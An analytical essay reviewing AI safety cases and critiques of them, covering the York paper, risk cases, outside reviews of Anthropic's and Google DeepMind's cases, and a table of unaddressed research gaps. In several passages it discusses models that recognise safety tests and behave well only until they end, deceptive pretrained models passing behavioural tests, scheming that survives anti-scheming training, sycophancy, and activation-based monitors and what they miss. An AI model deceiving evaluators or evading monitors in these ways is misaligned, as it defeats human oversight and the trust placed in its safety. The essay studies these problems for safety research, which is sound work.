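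For chemical or biological weapons, for example, their approach would have the developer start with the training data. Since nobody can remove every relevant document, the developer would then train the model to refuse harmful requests and add another safeguard for those that still got through. The risk owner would also have to accept any side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more.

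Feakins and his colleagues also raise narrower objections. The hacking template gives evidence for its claim about new kinds of attack but no argument connecting the two. The March 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues recommends that reviewers read a "risk case" (an argument that the system is dangerous) alongside the safety case, but the Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Feakins and his colleagues also ask whether a model with the wrong goal counts as a hazard only if it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides.

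Experience with real models mostly supports the York critics. Anthropic's work on Opus 4 ran into organisational problems that the sketches had largely left out. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case couldn't find a description of the system, its users or the hazards it might create, and they objected that the company relied only on tests of the model. In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, a developer must also show that its organisation and working methods are sound.

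The best reply is that a company can borrow methods such as keeping a hazard log or assigning responsibility for a risk from other industries whenever it chooses. But no other industry has had to certify a machine that might recognise a safety test and behave well until it was over. That problem needs years of research, so it made sense to focus the sketches on it.

The York paper's example safety case gives this reply some support. Part of it deals with a deceptive AI system and cites existing AI research as evidence, including the anti-scheming study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Feakins and his colleagues suggest that a developer might accept whatever scheming remains after anti-scheming training as residual risk. But the models in that study had also become better at recognising tests, so nobody knows how large that risk is. A developer that followed the standard procedure carefully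 would still face a gap the sketches had already named.

Their answer for extreme risks is also incomplete. They acknowledge that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite, and propose the British rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, a company can stop adding protections once their cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is out of proportion, so the company could never stop.

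The sketches probably named the right scientific gaps, but they omitted another kind that matters more for the models companies run today. Companies could have started work on the omitted gaps in 2024 without waiting for a research breakthrough.

### Why some gaps went unanswered

| Gap | Response | Likeliest reason for the shortfall | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that a pretrained model isn't already deceptive | None in the works discussed | Difficulty | None |
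| Missing features | One of two measurements, October 2025 | Changed methods, perhaps | Unlinked (provisional) |
| Private logs | Clio, December 2024 | Partly answered | Unlinked (provisional) |
| Updating a case | Proposals from 2024 on; Anthropic's regular reports | No owner | Unlinked (provisional) |
| Outside review | Reviews of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's cases | Cost and limited access | Unlinked (provisional) |
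| Numerical confidence | Barrett and colleagues, February 2025 | Difficulty | Rescoped |

Barrett and colleagues applied an existing engineering method to the claims and doubts in a particular template. They get the higher grade because their research question depended on that template.

The first gap probably has little follow-up because the problem is hard. A deceptive pretrained model might pass any behavioural test for deception, and Anthropic offered no experiment to start from. Difficulty probably also explains the lack of probabilities, since Barrett and colleagues tried to produce them and reported exactly where they got stuck.

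Scientific difficulty doesn't explain why the organisational gaps went unaddressed. The problem was probably that no one was responsible for them. UK AISI turned its sketch into questions for complexity theorists, economists and other specialists, and paid them to find answers, but academics can't decide when Anthropic should update a safety case or who at Google should be able to reject one. Buhl and colleagues divided these jobs between developers, governments and outside organisations, none of which had to act first. Some of the most detailed work came from what was in effect a volunteer taskforce at Arcadia Impact, whose members worked one day a week. It produced the confidence study and helped to produce the review of Google DeepMind's safety case.

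Four person-months for outside review is a trivial expense for a company that spends billions on computing. Delay and the disclosure of confidential information are probably bigger drawbacks.

The evidence that methods changed is weaker. Interpretability tools based on features did poorly in several of the auditing exercises, and OpenAI now monitors its models with detectors that read their internal activity. If developers rely on detectors trained to spot particular kinds of behaviour, they no longer need a complete dictionary of features. They still need to know what the detectors miss, so the gap may be no smaller for detectors than it was for feature dictionaries.
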